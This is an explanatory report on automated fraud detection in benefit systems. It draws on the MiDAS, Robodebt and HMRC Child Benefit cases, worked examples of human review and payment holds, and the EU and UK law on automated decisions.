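Suppose an employer reports paying a worker $3,000 during a quarter, but the worker claimed unemployment benefit for ten weeks of that quarter and reported no earnings. The worker may have hidden a job. She may also have earned the $3,000 in the three weeks before she lost the job, or the employer may have entered the payment in the wrong quarter. The mismatch doesn't show which of these happened, so, like a match with death records, it is only a reason to ask.

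Kohl, a law professor who specialises in unemployment insurance, describes how MiDAS could go from such a mismatch to a fraud determination without human review. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and a missing or late reply could lead to a finding of fraud. The agency could then reclaim the benefit and add a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a disputed $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000. It collected the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

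Claimants could appeal, but only if they learned about the finding in time. Someone who had found a new job and moved house might easily miss a questionnaire about an old claim, and the agency would then treat her silence as evidence against her.

Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project for unemployed workers, publicly criticised the system in August 2015. He told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could in itself be a good thing, because computers are cheaper and more consistent, but that the state was catching many innocent people. Consistency is an advantage only if the rule is right, because a system that applies a bad rule consistently makes the same mistake with every claimant in the same position.

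Michigan changed its policy that year to require employees to review and issue fraud determinations, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. The scale of the errors became clear later, after Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed for a review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

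The 93% refers to findings of fraud, so some of these claimants may have made an honest mistake and still owed part of the money, though not a penalty. The agency treated MiDAS's flags as determinations. If it had used them only to select cases for review, about 7% of those cases would have been fraud, a poor hit rate but one that might have been tolerable if each check was quick.

The state also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which its staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had examined roughly half of them and reversed about 44%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported 47.5% in a statement the same day, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

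This is some of the best available evidence on what officials add, because the same agency used the same system with and without them. Cases with staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those without. But the comparison was not an experiment, so staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and nobody has published how much they did on each one. Even with staff involved, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, which is an appalling rate.

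The final figures, reported by WKAR (2017), show that by August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70%. If those totals include the 22,427 cases from the earlier review, the state reversed about 58% of the rest. Staff involvement therefore seems to have prevented many wrong findings, though fewer than the early figures implied.

The agency began refunding more than $20.8m, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The class action Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency took much longer. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a $20m settlement for about 3,000 people, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). This was more than eight years after the state had stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone. The settlement averaged roughly $6,700 per person before any deductions.

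### Child Benefit: a flight out and no recorded return

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally lose it if they move abroad, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and the age of 16, so it had good reason to look for another source of information. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened when HMRC found one.

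HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Airlines supply these records before departure, so they include passengers who never board. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could appear to have stayed abroad. So could a family that flew from Belfast and returned through Dublin and across the land border.

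The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish residency by themselves. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for signs of a continuing British job before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining families and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. When HMRC expanded the programme in August 2025, it suspended payments without first checking payroll records.

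| By April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by a payroll check | 527, before any suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Other claimants found eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 |

HMRC dropped the check because the experienced compliance staff it had planned to use weren't available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead. Employees agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and nobody formally assessed the risk to families. HMRC did not tell the government board that was about to approve wider use of the data about the change, because it regarded the check as an internal matter.

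The data had also changed, because the Home Office searched the previous five years for absences instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some families came under suspicion because of a period abroad before their child was born.

HMRC told the auditors that it made no automated decisions and that its staff suspended the payments manually. The programme therefore went further than ordering the queue but stopped short of issuing debt notices, with staff holding payments on the basis of a match. But most of those employees seem to have had little to weigh. They had a record known to be incomplete, and the main check that might have contradicted it now came after the suspension. In the busiest week, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries.

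HMRC gave families a month to respond and asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. Travellers to the European Economic Area, who HMRC believes were the majority, also received a 14-page form with 73 questions. Before the rollout, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families. Its customer service specialists did not help design the letters.

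HMRC learned of the problem mostly from calls to its phone lines. Calls about the programme rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't rise, so managers watching only that number would have missed the problem. By mid-October HMRC knew it had to act, yet it opened the most new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October. In the last week of October, journalists at The Detail and the Guardian exposed the wrongful suspensions, starting with families in Northern Ireland. HMRC then stopped opening new enquiries, ran a simpler payroll check on the open ones and let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone.

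### How many families were still entitled?

About 14,400 of the 23,794 claimants (61%) were still entitled to Child Benefit, around 9,300 were ineligible, and about 100 cases remained open. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave Parliament's Treasury Committee these figures as of 27 July 2026. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible.

Earlier figures were higher. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) states that HMRC had reinstated payments in over 70% of cases by January. HMRC later found recording errors in its first reports, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). At the end of November, 92% of closed cases were eligible, but this overstated the share across the whole programme because HMRC settled eligible claims faster.

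Even the latest count of ineligible claimants, 9,300, may be slightly too high. Like DWP's fraud figures, it may include people who did not reply, since HMRC's process was to end their payments. Marks doesn't say how many of the 9,300 did not reply. The count has already fallen from about 9,600 in March, as people asked for their cases to be looked at again.

The missing payroll check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. The pilot included the check, but HMRC still suspended payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them, 39% of the families it suspended. If HMRC had run the simpler payroll check at the start of the rollout, it would have spared about 5,300 families. The share of ineligible claimants among the remaining suspended families would have risen from 39% to about 50%, and HMRC would still have wrongly stopped payments to about 9,100 families.

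The more important change came in March 2026, when HMRC restarted the programme and gave claimants at least a month to respond. It now suspends a payment at that stage only if the claimant fails to respond in that time. It also put the payroll check back at the start, added ferry and rail records, excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and cut the kinds of evidence it first asks for from four to two. By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases, the claimant was ineligible. That is encouraging, though most of the cases were still open.

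Waiting a month before suspending payments would have cost HMRC little, though it had defended immediate suspension by pointing to the high share of ineligible claims in the pilot. At 2026-27 rates, Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for one child and £44.95 for two. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for an extra month would have cost about £1.1m if each had one child and £1.8m if each had two. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60m, so it could have kept nearly all of that without first cutting off 14,400 entitled families.

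HMRC restored the missing payments and apologised. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. The low total may mean that few families suffered a lasting loss, as HMRC suggests, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation. HMRC also handled over 22,500 calls. Marks now expects the programme to save less than the £350m the government had forecast over five years.

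### Which of these failures would a human decision have prevented?

All three programmes could have gone wrong without machine learning. Robodebt's calculation was a division by 26. A fixed rule would have been enough for MiDAS to treat a mismatch as fraud, and the Home Office looked up names in passenger lists. The failures had several causes, and a human decision would have addressed only some of them.

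| Cause | Robodebt | MiDAS | Child Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False inference | A yearly average equals earnings in each fortnight | A mismatch or a missing reply means fraud | No recorded return means the family lives abroad |
| Missing data | When people earned the money | Why the records differed and what the claimant intended | Cancelled trips and returns by land, sea or rail |
| Burden of proof | Find old payslips | Answer a questionnaire in time | Supply tickets, statements and letters |
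| Lost human check | Staff no longer investigated most matches | No official reviewed the automated findings | Staff checked payroll records only after suspension |
| Scale | More than 400,000 people | 53,633 cases | 23,794 claimants |

A competent official who had to explain each debt under Robodebt would have seen that an annual total doesn't show what someone earned in March, and could have asked the employer for payslips. But that helps only if the official is allowed to reject the averaged income, because an official who follows an unlawful instruction produces an unlawful debt, however carefully she reads the file. Robodebt's first year, from July 2015, was officially a manual programme, and the total of unlawful debts includes that year.

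People higher up also had chances to stop the scheme. One employee, Colleen Taylor, tried to raise concerns inside the department in 2017, without success. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct over Robodebt. Officials' misleading advice was a human failure that adding a caseworker at the end of the process would not have fixed. Someone with the power to halt the scheme had to be willing to act on the legal advice.

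Human decisions would have helped most in Michigan, because an interview can sometimes reveal what a person intended. Federal due process rules also require human review of fraud charges, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). Error rates of 93% without staff and roughly half with some staff involvement suggest that even a limited human role prevented many wrong findings. The remaining errors suggest that some employees saw too little information or trusted the system too much, as officials did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

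In the British case, people did make the decisions, at least formally. They lacked payroll data that HMRC already held and information that only the families could provide. Checking the payroll data would have prevented a little over a third of the wrongful suspensions. To prevent most of the rest, HMRC would have had to ask the families and wait for an answer, which it could have done with or without automation.

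Ending a benefit because a form hasn't arrived is a mistake whether an official or a computer does it, because having a person decide doesn't change who has to prove what. The agency has to decide in advance that silence alone doesn't establish fraud or a debt, and that it will first look for the evidence in its own records.

Officials are slow and expensive, but their slowness can limit how many people a faulty programme harms. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, Australia's staff would have needed about 20 years to reach the 400,000 people whom Robodebt reached in little more than four. Tribunals had rejected income averaging long before the scheme ended, so a slower programme would have harmed far fewer people before the courts did the same. But a human step limits the damage only if it takes real time. HMRC's staff opened more than 5,000 enquiries in one week, with a suspension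 in nearly every case, when managers already knew that something was wrong.

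## Why is a system that only detects argued to be safer?

In a system that only detects, a score can trigger a review, but only an official can refuse a claim, cut a payment or demand money back. Thomas recommended something close to this when he told Congress that agencies need a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews the software's output and makes the final decision.

Supporters of systems that only detect argue that flags are often wrong, that a mistaken refusal does more harm than a mistaken review, and that the data often lack the facts that would settle a case. A single faulty rule can also produce the same mistake in thousands of cases. They also argue that a government that takes money from someone should have to prove its case and give reasons, and that somebody should be answerable for the decision. Most of these arguments are right, but some support safeguards other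 than a human decision.

### What the reviewer adds

In the hypothetical batch of 100,000 claims, the model flagged 1,800 wrong claims and 4,850 correct ones. If the agency automatically refuses every flagged claim, it denies 4,850 people money they are entitled to. If officials review the flagged claims instead, the result depends on how well they review them. The table compares automatic refusal with two kinds of reviewer. Careful reviewers refuse 5% of the correct claims and approve 10% of the wrong ones. The others defer to the flag in half the cases and judge the rest correctly.

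| | Automatic refusal | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who defer half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims refused | 4,850 | 243 | 2,425 |
| Wrong claims refused | 1,800 | 1,620 | 1,800 |
| Wrong claims paid despite a flag | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Share of flags that end in refusal | 100% | 28% | 64% |

Careful reviewers prevent 95% of the wrongful refusals, and deferential ones prevent half. If each review costs £60, the agency spends £399,000 either way. Each wrongful refusal prevented then costs £87 with careful reviewers and £165 with deferential ones. Even deferential review may therefore be worth paying for when a claim is worth several hundred pounds.

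An agency that counts every refusal as a correct flag, as DWP does for its advances model, would report a hit rate of 64% with deferential reviewers and 28% with careful ones (bottom row of the table). The true rate is 27%, so deferential reviewing would make the model look much better to managers than it is.

A defender of automation can reply that the agency chose a bad threshold, but a stricter one would also reduce the savings. If 95% of the 200 highest-scoring claims are wrong, refusing them all automatically would deny only 10 correct claims, but it would save only the £12,000 it would cost for officials to review them. The agency would also need to have already checked many high-scoring claims to know that the 95% figure was true.

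Fraud is often much rarer than the 3% in this example. In California, it has historically made up less than 1% of claims for unemployment benefits, according to a state report covered by LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet. If 1% of claims were fraudulent, roughly nine in ten of the same model's flags would be wrong.

### Mistakes that differ in cost

O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, points out that the Dutch government gained when its accusations of childcare benefit fraud were right, while families suffered all the harm when the accusations were wrong. Reviews shift a little of the burden to the agency, because it has to spend staff time before it can take anything.

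A person whose claim is reviewed by mistake loses some hours and probably some sleep. If the claim is refused by mistake, they have to gather the same evidence for an appeal while going without the money they claimed. Many people never appeal. If 30% of the 4,850 wrongly refused claimants appealed and all of them won, 3,395 would still go without. The agency would not hear from them and might conclude that it had been right to flag their claims.

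However, reviews cause harm of their own, such as discouraging people from claiming, and they harm far more people. About 906,000 people with correct claims have gone through a Targeted Case Review, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information*. The share of reviews that found an incorrect claim fell from 32% in the programme's first year to 20% in its third.

For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through one of these reviews. They concluded that these accounts raise significant questions about whether the process can stay fair. This sample is too small to show how common bad experiences are, but DWP's totals mean that even a problem affecting 1% of people with correct claims would affect about 9,000 people.

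DWP argues that its reviews protect claimants from falling into debt. They do protect someone whose overpayment would otherwise have grown for another year, but they don't help the four in five whose claims were correct.

A review is clearly better than an automatic refusal for any given flag, but this doesn't show that the agency should have raised the flag. Managers who think reviews are harmless may lower the threshold, and if they lowered it until the model flagged 10% of correct claims, 9,700 people would have to prove their claims were correct, instead of 4,850. O'Sullivan goes further, arguing that mass surveillance of the poor is wrong even when errors fall equally on every group. Even someone who disagrees with that can think a detection-only design needs a minimum hit rate, below which the agency stops the reviews or finds a better way to select them.

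### Facts missing from the data

British passenger records listed one mother as having taken a flight when she was in hospital with sepsis, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. A more accurate model would not have helped her, because her passenger record looked the same as that of someone who had boarded. HMRC could find out that she hadn't flown only by asking her or checking other records. Even the payroll check that HMRC dropped would have missed some families, because payroll records don't cover the self-employed.

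Software can send a letter asking for evidence as well as a person can. An official is useful when the reply is something no form covers, such as a hospital discharge note or an explanation that the claimant's sister has the same name. An official who sees only the data that produced the flag, and has no time to ask for more, adds very little.

Some decisions don't depend on missing facts, and for these a clear rule may be safer than an official's discretion. When a child turns 16, Child Benefit stops automatically unless the parent confirms that the child is staying in education or training. The parent knows the date years in advance, and the rule is the same for everyone. If officials decided each case, one might accept a late form from a polite caller while another refused it.

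American rules on data matching make a similar distinction. The Social Security Administration says it must normally verify matched data independently before it acts against someone. It can skip this step when its data integrity board has approved an exception for reliable data about who receives a federal benefit and how much. This seems sensible, since the government made those payments itself.

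The case for having a person decide is therefore strong when the system has to infer something, such as that a family lives abroad because it has no recorded return flight, but weak when the system reads a fact from a reliable record and the law makes that fact decisive. People still need a warning and a quick way to correct the record, because even death records are sometimes wrong.

### One rule, thousands of cases

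Human and software mistakes can be equally likely but have very different consequences. Suppose a rule has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. If software applies it to the 4,850 people with correct claims in the example, there is a 5% chance that all of them suffer and a 95% chance that none do.

Now suppose 20 officials share the cases, and each has a separate 5% chance of misunderstanding the rule. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same, about 243. The chance that at least one official misunderstands the rule is 64%, but the chance that five or more do, which would affect at least 1,200 people, is only 0.3%. Disagreement between officials also alerts their managers to a problem, whereas software applies a bad rule the same way in every case.

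This advantage disappears if all the officials follow the same faulty instruction, as HMRC's staff did when they suspended Child Benefit. Software mistakes can also be easier to correct. An agency that finds a faulty line of code can fix it in an afternoon and list everyone affected, while tracing one confused caseworker's mistakes might take years.

The danger of scale is mostly a reason to start slowly. When HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked the handling of every case, according to the National Audit Office. It had opened as many as 5,240 a week the previous autumn. A weekly cap limits the harm from a fault whether a person or a machine makes the decision. If a fault takes ten weeks to notice, it affects 500 families at the lower rate and over 50,000 at the higher one.

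### Slow officials and fast fraud

Human decisions make people wait, a drawback that the worked example leaves out. California's experience during the pandemic illustrates this. A state strike team estimated that in September 2020 the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, had a backlog of 1.6 million claims, all more than three weeks late. The estimate appears in a briefing by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), which advises the state legislature. The office's later report, *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), found that EDD delayed payments to roughly 5 million workers during the pandemic.

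The decisions were not reliable either. The same office estimated that improper denials deprive eligible workers of $500 million to $1 billion a year, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California unemployment program too focused on fraud, slow to pay benefits* (2022). It is unclear how many of those denials a person had properly considered, so the figure can't show whether officials do better or worse than software. It does show that an agency can wrongly refuse people on a large scale even when no risk score refuses claims by itself. Officials can also be biased, as Amsterdam found when it measured its own caseworkers' errors.

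In January 2021, EDD officials said they had confirmed at least $11.4 billion in fraudulent payments since March 2020 (LAist, 2021). Thomas notes that organised groups may submit thousands of applications within a short period, often with similar identifying details. An office that can review 500 cases a week would need 20 weeks to clear 10,000 fake claims, and honest applicants would wait in the same queue.

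The most serious objection to a detection-only system is that it is too slow, and carefully reviewing every claim wouldn't fix that. But officials don't have to investigate 10,000 fake claims separately. If 400 of them name the same bank account, an official can investigate the account first, then give each applicant a short time to respond before refusing the claims. Software can also require proof of identity before releasing any money, without refusing the claim or deciding whether the person is entitled to payment.

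California did this with an outside service called ID.me. LAist reported that a state audit found the service sped up claims, with more than 90% of applications now going through automatically, but was also a barrier to many legitimate applicants. Someone who can't pass an identity check gets no money, and because her claim hasn't been refused, she has no decision to appeal. Such an automated check fits a detection-only design only if people who fail it can quickly reach an official who can verify them another way.

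### Proof, reasons and someone to answer

O'Sullivan complains that a flagged benefit recipient can rarely see the score or the data behind it, so the burden of proof falls on the party with the least information. In *Targeted case reviews*, Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) add the practical argument that DWP needs fair process to keep its review programme legitimate.

The claimant often has more of the relevant information than the agency. Only the family really knows where a child sleeps, and no agency could prove from its own files that a self-employed plumber had no cash earnings. An agency can reasonably expect people to supply evidence that only they have, especially when they first apply. But it should check its own records before it asks, and say which fact it doubts and why. Chas Alamo, an analyst at the Legislative Analyst's Office, told Jefferson Public Radio that EDD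 flagged legitimate claims and then demanded information it already had in its databases.

A detection-only design makes it easier to give reasons that a claimant can answer, since the official has to support a refusal with evidence that doesn't depend on the risk score. A claimant can't answer a risk score of 0.83, but if she is told that her employer reported £900 in March and she reported nothing, she can produce a payslip showing that she earned the money in February.

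Limiting the system to detection also makes DWP's secrecy about how it selects cases easier to defend. If a score could justify a refusal, a claimant would need to see the formula to contest the refusal. If the official relies only on evidence, DWP can keep the formula secret and still disclose everything behind the decision. But claimants can't find out why DWP selected them, so someone independent has to check whether the selection is fair.

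The remaining part of the argument is about responsibility, because a person whose payments have stopped needs to find somebody who can restart them. In the winter of 2020-21, both EDD and its contractor, Bank of America, froze Californians' benefit accounts, and each blamed the other, according to a timeline by the California Senate Republican Caucus (2024). The caucus was in opposition and had every reason to make the agency look bad, but the problem it describes is common.

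Putting an official's name on each decision helps with that, but it can turn a junior employee into a scapegoat. The temporary staff who suspended Child Benefit had not chosen to use the passenger data or to drop the payroll check. A caseworker can reasonably answer for how she weighed one family's evidence, but somebody with the power to stop the programme has to answer for the rest.

### Approving automatically and refusing by hand

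One compromise is to let software approve low-risk claims and leave every refusal to an official. The US Small Business Administration did something like this in November 2020, when it introduced a machine learning tool that rated loan forgiveness applications by fraud risk. Thomas reports that the agency used it to clear batches of low-risk loans that an earlier automated screening had flagged.

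In the worked example, the agency would automatically approve the 93,350 claims that the model did not flag. Of these, 1,200 are wrong, or about 1.3%. Reviewing all 93,350 at £60 each would cost £5.6 million, or at least £4,668 for each error found. Automatic approval is clearly the better choice if a typical error costs £500, but not if it costs £10,000.

The calculation assumes that the pattern of errors stays the same, but organised fraudsters will try to change it. Suppose a gang works out what a low-risk claim looks like and submits 5,000 of them over a weekend. If the software pays them all at £500 each, the agency has lost £2.5 million by Monday. In a similar situation, California's EDD stopped automatically approving backdated claims in September 2020, after a sudden rise in claims under a new federal programme for the self-employed. It already had 1.6 million claims waiting, so it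 was protecting public money partly by making people in the queue wait longer.

The agency therefore needs a way to know when automatic approval is still safe. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a method for private fraud teams that sort transactions into those to approve, review or block. The organisation sets separate limits on the share of approved transactions that may be fraudulent and the share of blocked ones that may be legitimate. It then audits transactions at random and automates an action only if the results show with high confidence that its error rate is below its limit.

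Suppose the benefit agency wants to be 95% confident that no more than 2% of its automatic approvals are wrong. Under Deng's formula, it would need about 2,100 random audits if the audits found errors at the true rate of 1.3%. That is almost a third of the number of flagged cases its staff already review.

Old audits are weaker evidence of the current error rate than new ones. Deng proves that past results alone can never guarantee the current error rate. The outcomes of the latest cases are still unknown, so the same records are consistent with all of the new approvals being fraudulent or none of them. The agency therefore has to assume a maximum speed at which the error rate can rise. If it assumes that the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, and its audits are three months old on average, they must show an error rate below 1.7% instead of 2%, which would take about 5,300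 audits.

Deng tested the method on three sets of financial data with simulated audits. Assuming no change over time, the method allowed automatic decisions on 67% to 84% of cases, and staff had to look at 24% to 46%. These groups overlap because staff audit some of the automated cases. Results may well differ for benefit claims, and the outcome of a benefit review is more open to dispute than a finding that a card payment was fraudulent.

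Deng's method would also permit automatic blocking where the audits support it, which a detection-only design would not. If careful audits showed that 99.5% of a certain kind of flag were right, software might well refuse fewer honest people than officials do. The best argument for still limiting software to detection is that a cap on the average error rate limits the agency's overall errors but doesn't protect any particular claimant. A government can spread a £500 loss from a mistaken approval over millions of taxpayers, while an honest person wrongly refused £500 of benefit bears the whole loss herself, so it is reasonable to spend more on preventing her loss than the government's.

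Under the compromise, unequal selection also causes unequal waits, because only people with high scores have to wait for an official before they get their money.

### The rent is due while the agency checks

A payment hold is the hardest case for a detection-only design because the claimant goes without money even though nobody has refused the claim. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), EDD stopped payments on 1.1 million claims it had flagged as potentially fraudulent, without first warning the workers. More than 600,000 people with legitimate claims missed weeks of payments before EDD unfroze their accounts. The other claims were not necessarily fraudulent, since some honest people may have failed to get through the process.

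DWP's Risk Review Team, set up in May 2020 to deal with organised fraud, has also relied on holds. Stevens reports in *Risky business*, an April 2022 article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, that the team had suspended 174,000 claims by February 2022 and had lifted only 5,346 of those suspensions, or 3%. We would expect a low figure if criminals had made most of the claims with stolen identities, because criminals tend to disappear when questioned. But honest claimants who gave up would look the same in these statistics.

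Some of the claimants were certainly real people. Kate Osamor, a London MP, told Parliament that DWP had suspended the payments of 29 of her constituents, one of them for 11 months. All 29 were Bulgarian nationals. DWP said nationality played no part in its risk scores, but also that it could not report the nationality of the people whose payments it had suspended. Stevens describes another claimant whose payments DWP stopped six weeks before it asked her for information. She supplied it within days and asked for updates more than 30 times, but six months later she was still waiting.

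A hold can leave people with fewer rights than a refusal. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, but if DWP won't lift a suspension, the only way to challenge it is judicial review. This is a court case about whether the department acted lawfully, and few people who can't pay their rent are able to bring one.

The cost of a hold to honest people depends on the hit rate. If everyone receives the same weekly amount:

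money withheld from entitled people for every £1 withheld from others = (1 − hit rate) / hit rate

This ratio is £2.69 in the worked example and was about £1.55 in HMRC's Child Benefit rollout. It is the same for a hold of one week or ten. The harm to a family probably grows faster than the length of the hold, because most people can borrow for a week, but after two months they may face eviction. Shortening a hold therefore tends to prevent more harm than it costs in savings. By the end of December 2025, two months after it stopped making these suspensions, HMRC had closed 93% of the enquiries into entitled families, but about 1,000 of these families still had open cases.

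Agencies have a better case for holding a first payment than for stopping one that a household already relies on. A new applicant may not be a real person, and the agency will probably never recover money it sends to someone using a stolen identity. With an existing claim, the agency usually has a history to check and can ask questions while it keeps paying.

An old American law offers a starting point for a rule. In *Public Law 100-503* (1988), the U.S. Congress barred agencies from suspending or reducing a federal benefit because of a data match until they had told the person what they had found and how to contest it. They must then wait for a notice period to end, which is either the one in the programme's own rules or 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* notes that agencies have interpreted the scope of the law differently, partly because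 the official guidance was unclear. A rule for risk scores should therefore say explicitly that delaying a payment counts as acting against someone. It should also cover at least the following points:

- For an existing payment, an official has to check the agency's own records and ask the claimant before holding anything. The hold can start only if the claimant doesn't reply in time or the reply makes the doubt more serious.
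- Software may hold a first payment by itself, but only for a few days and only when there are specific signs of a false identity or an organised attack, such as many claims that share a bank account.
- The agency tells the person on the first day which fact is in doubt, what evidence would settle it and how to reach someone who can release the money.
- The hold ends on a fixed date unless an official records a reason to extend it. DWP's guidance already recommended looking at each suspension again within a month, but the money stayed suspended if nobody did.
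- The agency pays enough for rent and food during a longer hold once it has confirmed that the claimant is a real person. DWP's standard suspension letters invited people to get in touch if they faced hardship, but Stevens found that the letters in suspected fraud cases did not.
- Someone outside the team that imposed the hold can review it within days.
- The agency publishes how many payments it holds, how many it later releases in full, and how long the slowest tenth of people wait. Neither HMRC nor DWP could say how long its suspensions lasted on average.

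These protections would cost money. Suppose the agency in the example pays everyone it has flagged £50 a week instead of £100 during the four weeks it spends checking them. It would pay £360,000 to people with wrong claims, some of which it would never get back. It would also pay £970,000 on time to people who were entitled to it. A gang that could pass the identity check would exploit the rule, so the agency might have to suspend these payments during a large attack. A senior official should have to make that decision publicly and set an end date for the suspension.

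## What does the law require before a score may affect a citizen?

Few laws stop an agency from scoring claims or tax returns. Most restrict what the agency may do with the result, and some of the strictest apply only to automated decisions. A score can therefore change how an agency treats someone without triggering those rules.

### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that affect them legally or to a similar degree. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards. A benefit agency will nearly always need a law that authorises its automated decisions.

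An agency with a detection-only design would argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to it because officials make all its decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly argued that its customers made the decisions. It had given a lender negative information about a woman, known in court as OQ, and the lender then turned her down. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

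The EU Court of Justice rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that a "decision" can include calculating a probability about a person. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated, and it affected OQ significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on the scores and refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The score was therefore a decision in its own right, even though the lender, not SCHUFA, refused the loan.

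The court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Suppose a benefit agency's model flags 1,000 claims and officials refuse 970 of them. This looks a lot like the SCHUFA case, but the agency could reply that it both scores and decides the claims, so it can explain the whole process and there is no loophole to close. That reply is weaker if one public body scores people and another acts on the result.

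The agency could also say that its officials refused the 970 claims based on evidence that the claims were wrong, and used the flag only to choose which ones to check. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved, so a court could reach a different result for another score. The agency would need records of what its officials checked, because the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the model was excellent or the officials accepted its flags without checking them.

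A low refusal rate can also be misleading. In the previous section's worked example, reviewers deferred to the flag half the time and refused 64% of flagged claims. That is well short of "almost all", yet in half the cases nobody had really considered the claim.

SCHUFA was about lenders, so applying it to benefit agencies involves some guesswork. These are the most likely answers:

| What follows a flag | Does Article 22 apply? |
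|---|---|
| Officials check the evidence and refuse 28% of flagged claims, while payments continue | Probably not |
| Officials refuse nearly every flagged claim and rarely look at other evidence | Probably |
| Officials defer to the flag half the time and refuse 64% of flagged claims | Unclear |
| Software stops a benefit for weeks before anyone looks at the case | Probably, because the hold itself can do serious harm |

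If Article 22 applies, the agency can still automate the decision if a law authorises it. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a permitted purpose. According to the CJEU, the authorising law must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. It must also require measures to limit errors and prevent discrimination. EU data protection law therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will make the original decision.

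The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with rules that have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

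A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An agency that wanted software to refuse a disability benefit on medical grounds would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. It could automatically refuse a claim because of undeclared wages without meeting either condition, at least under data protection law. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change would remove an existing right for every decision that doesn't use sensitive data.

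Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was produced by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, says that human review has to be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent.

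Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to rule out thirty-second reviews or to declare them sufficient. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the rules on automation as long as a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

The British test concerns what the official did, while SCHUFA concerns how much the score influenced the decision. Suppose an official spends an hour on each flagged claim but trusts the model so much that she refuses nearly all of them. A British court might find her involvement meaningful, but the EU court might still treat the score as the decision.

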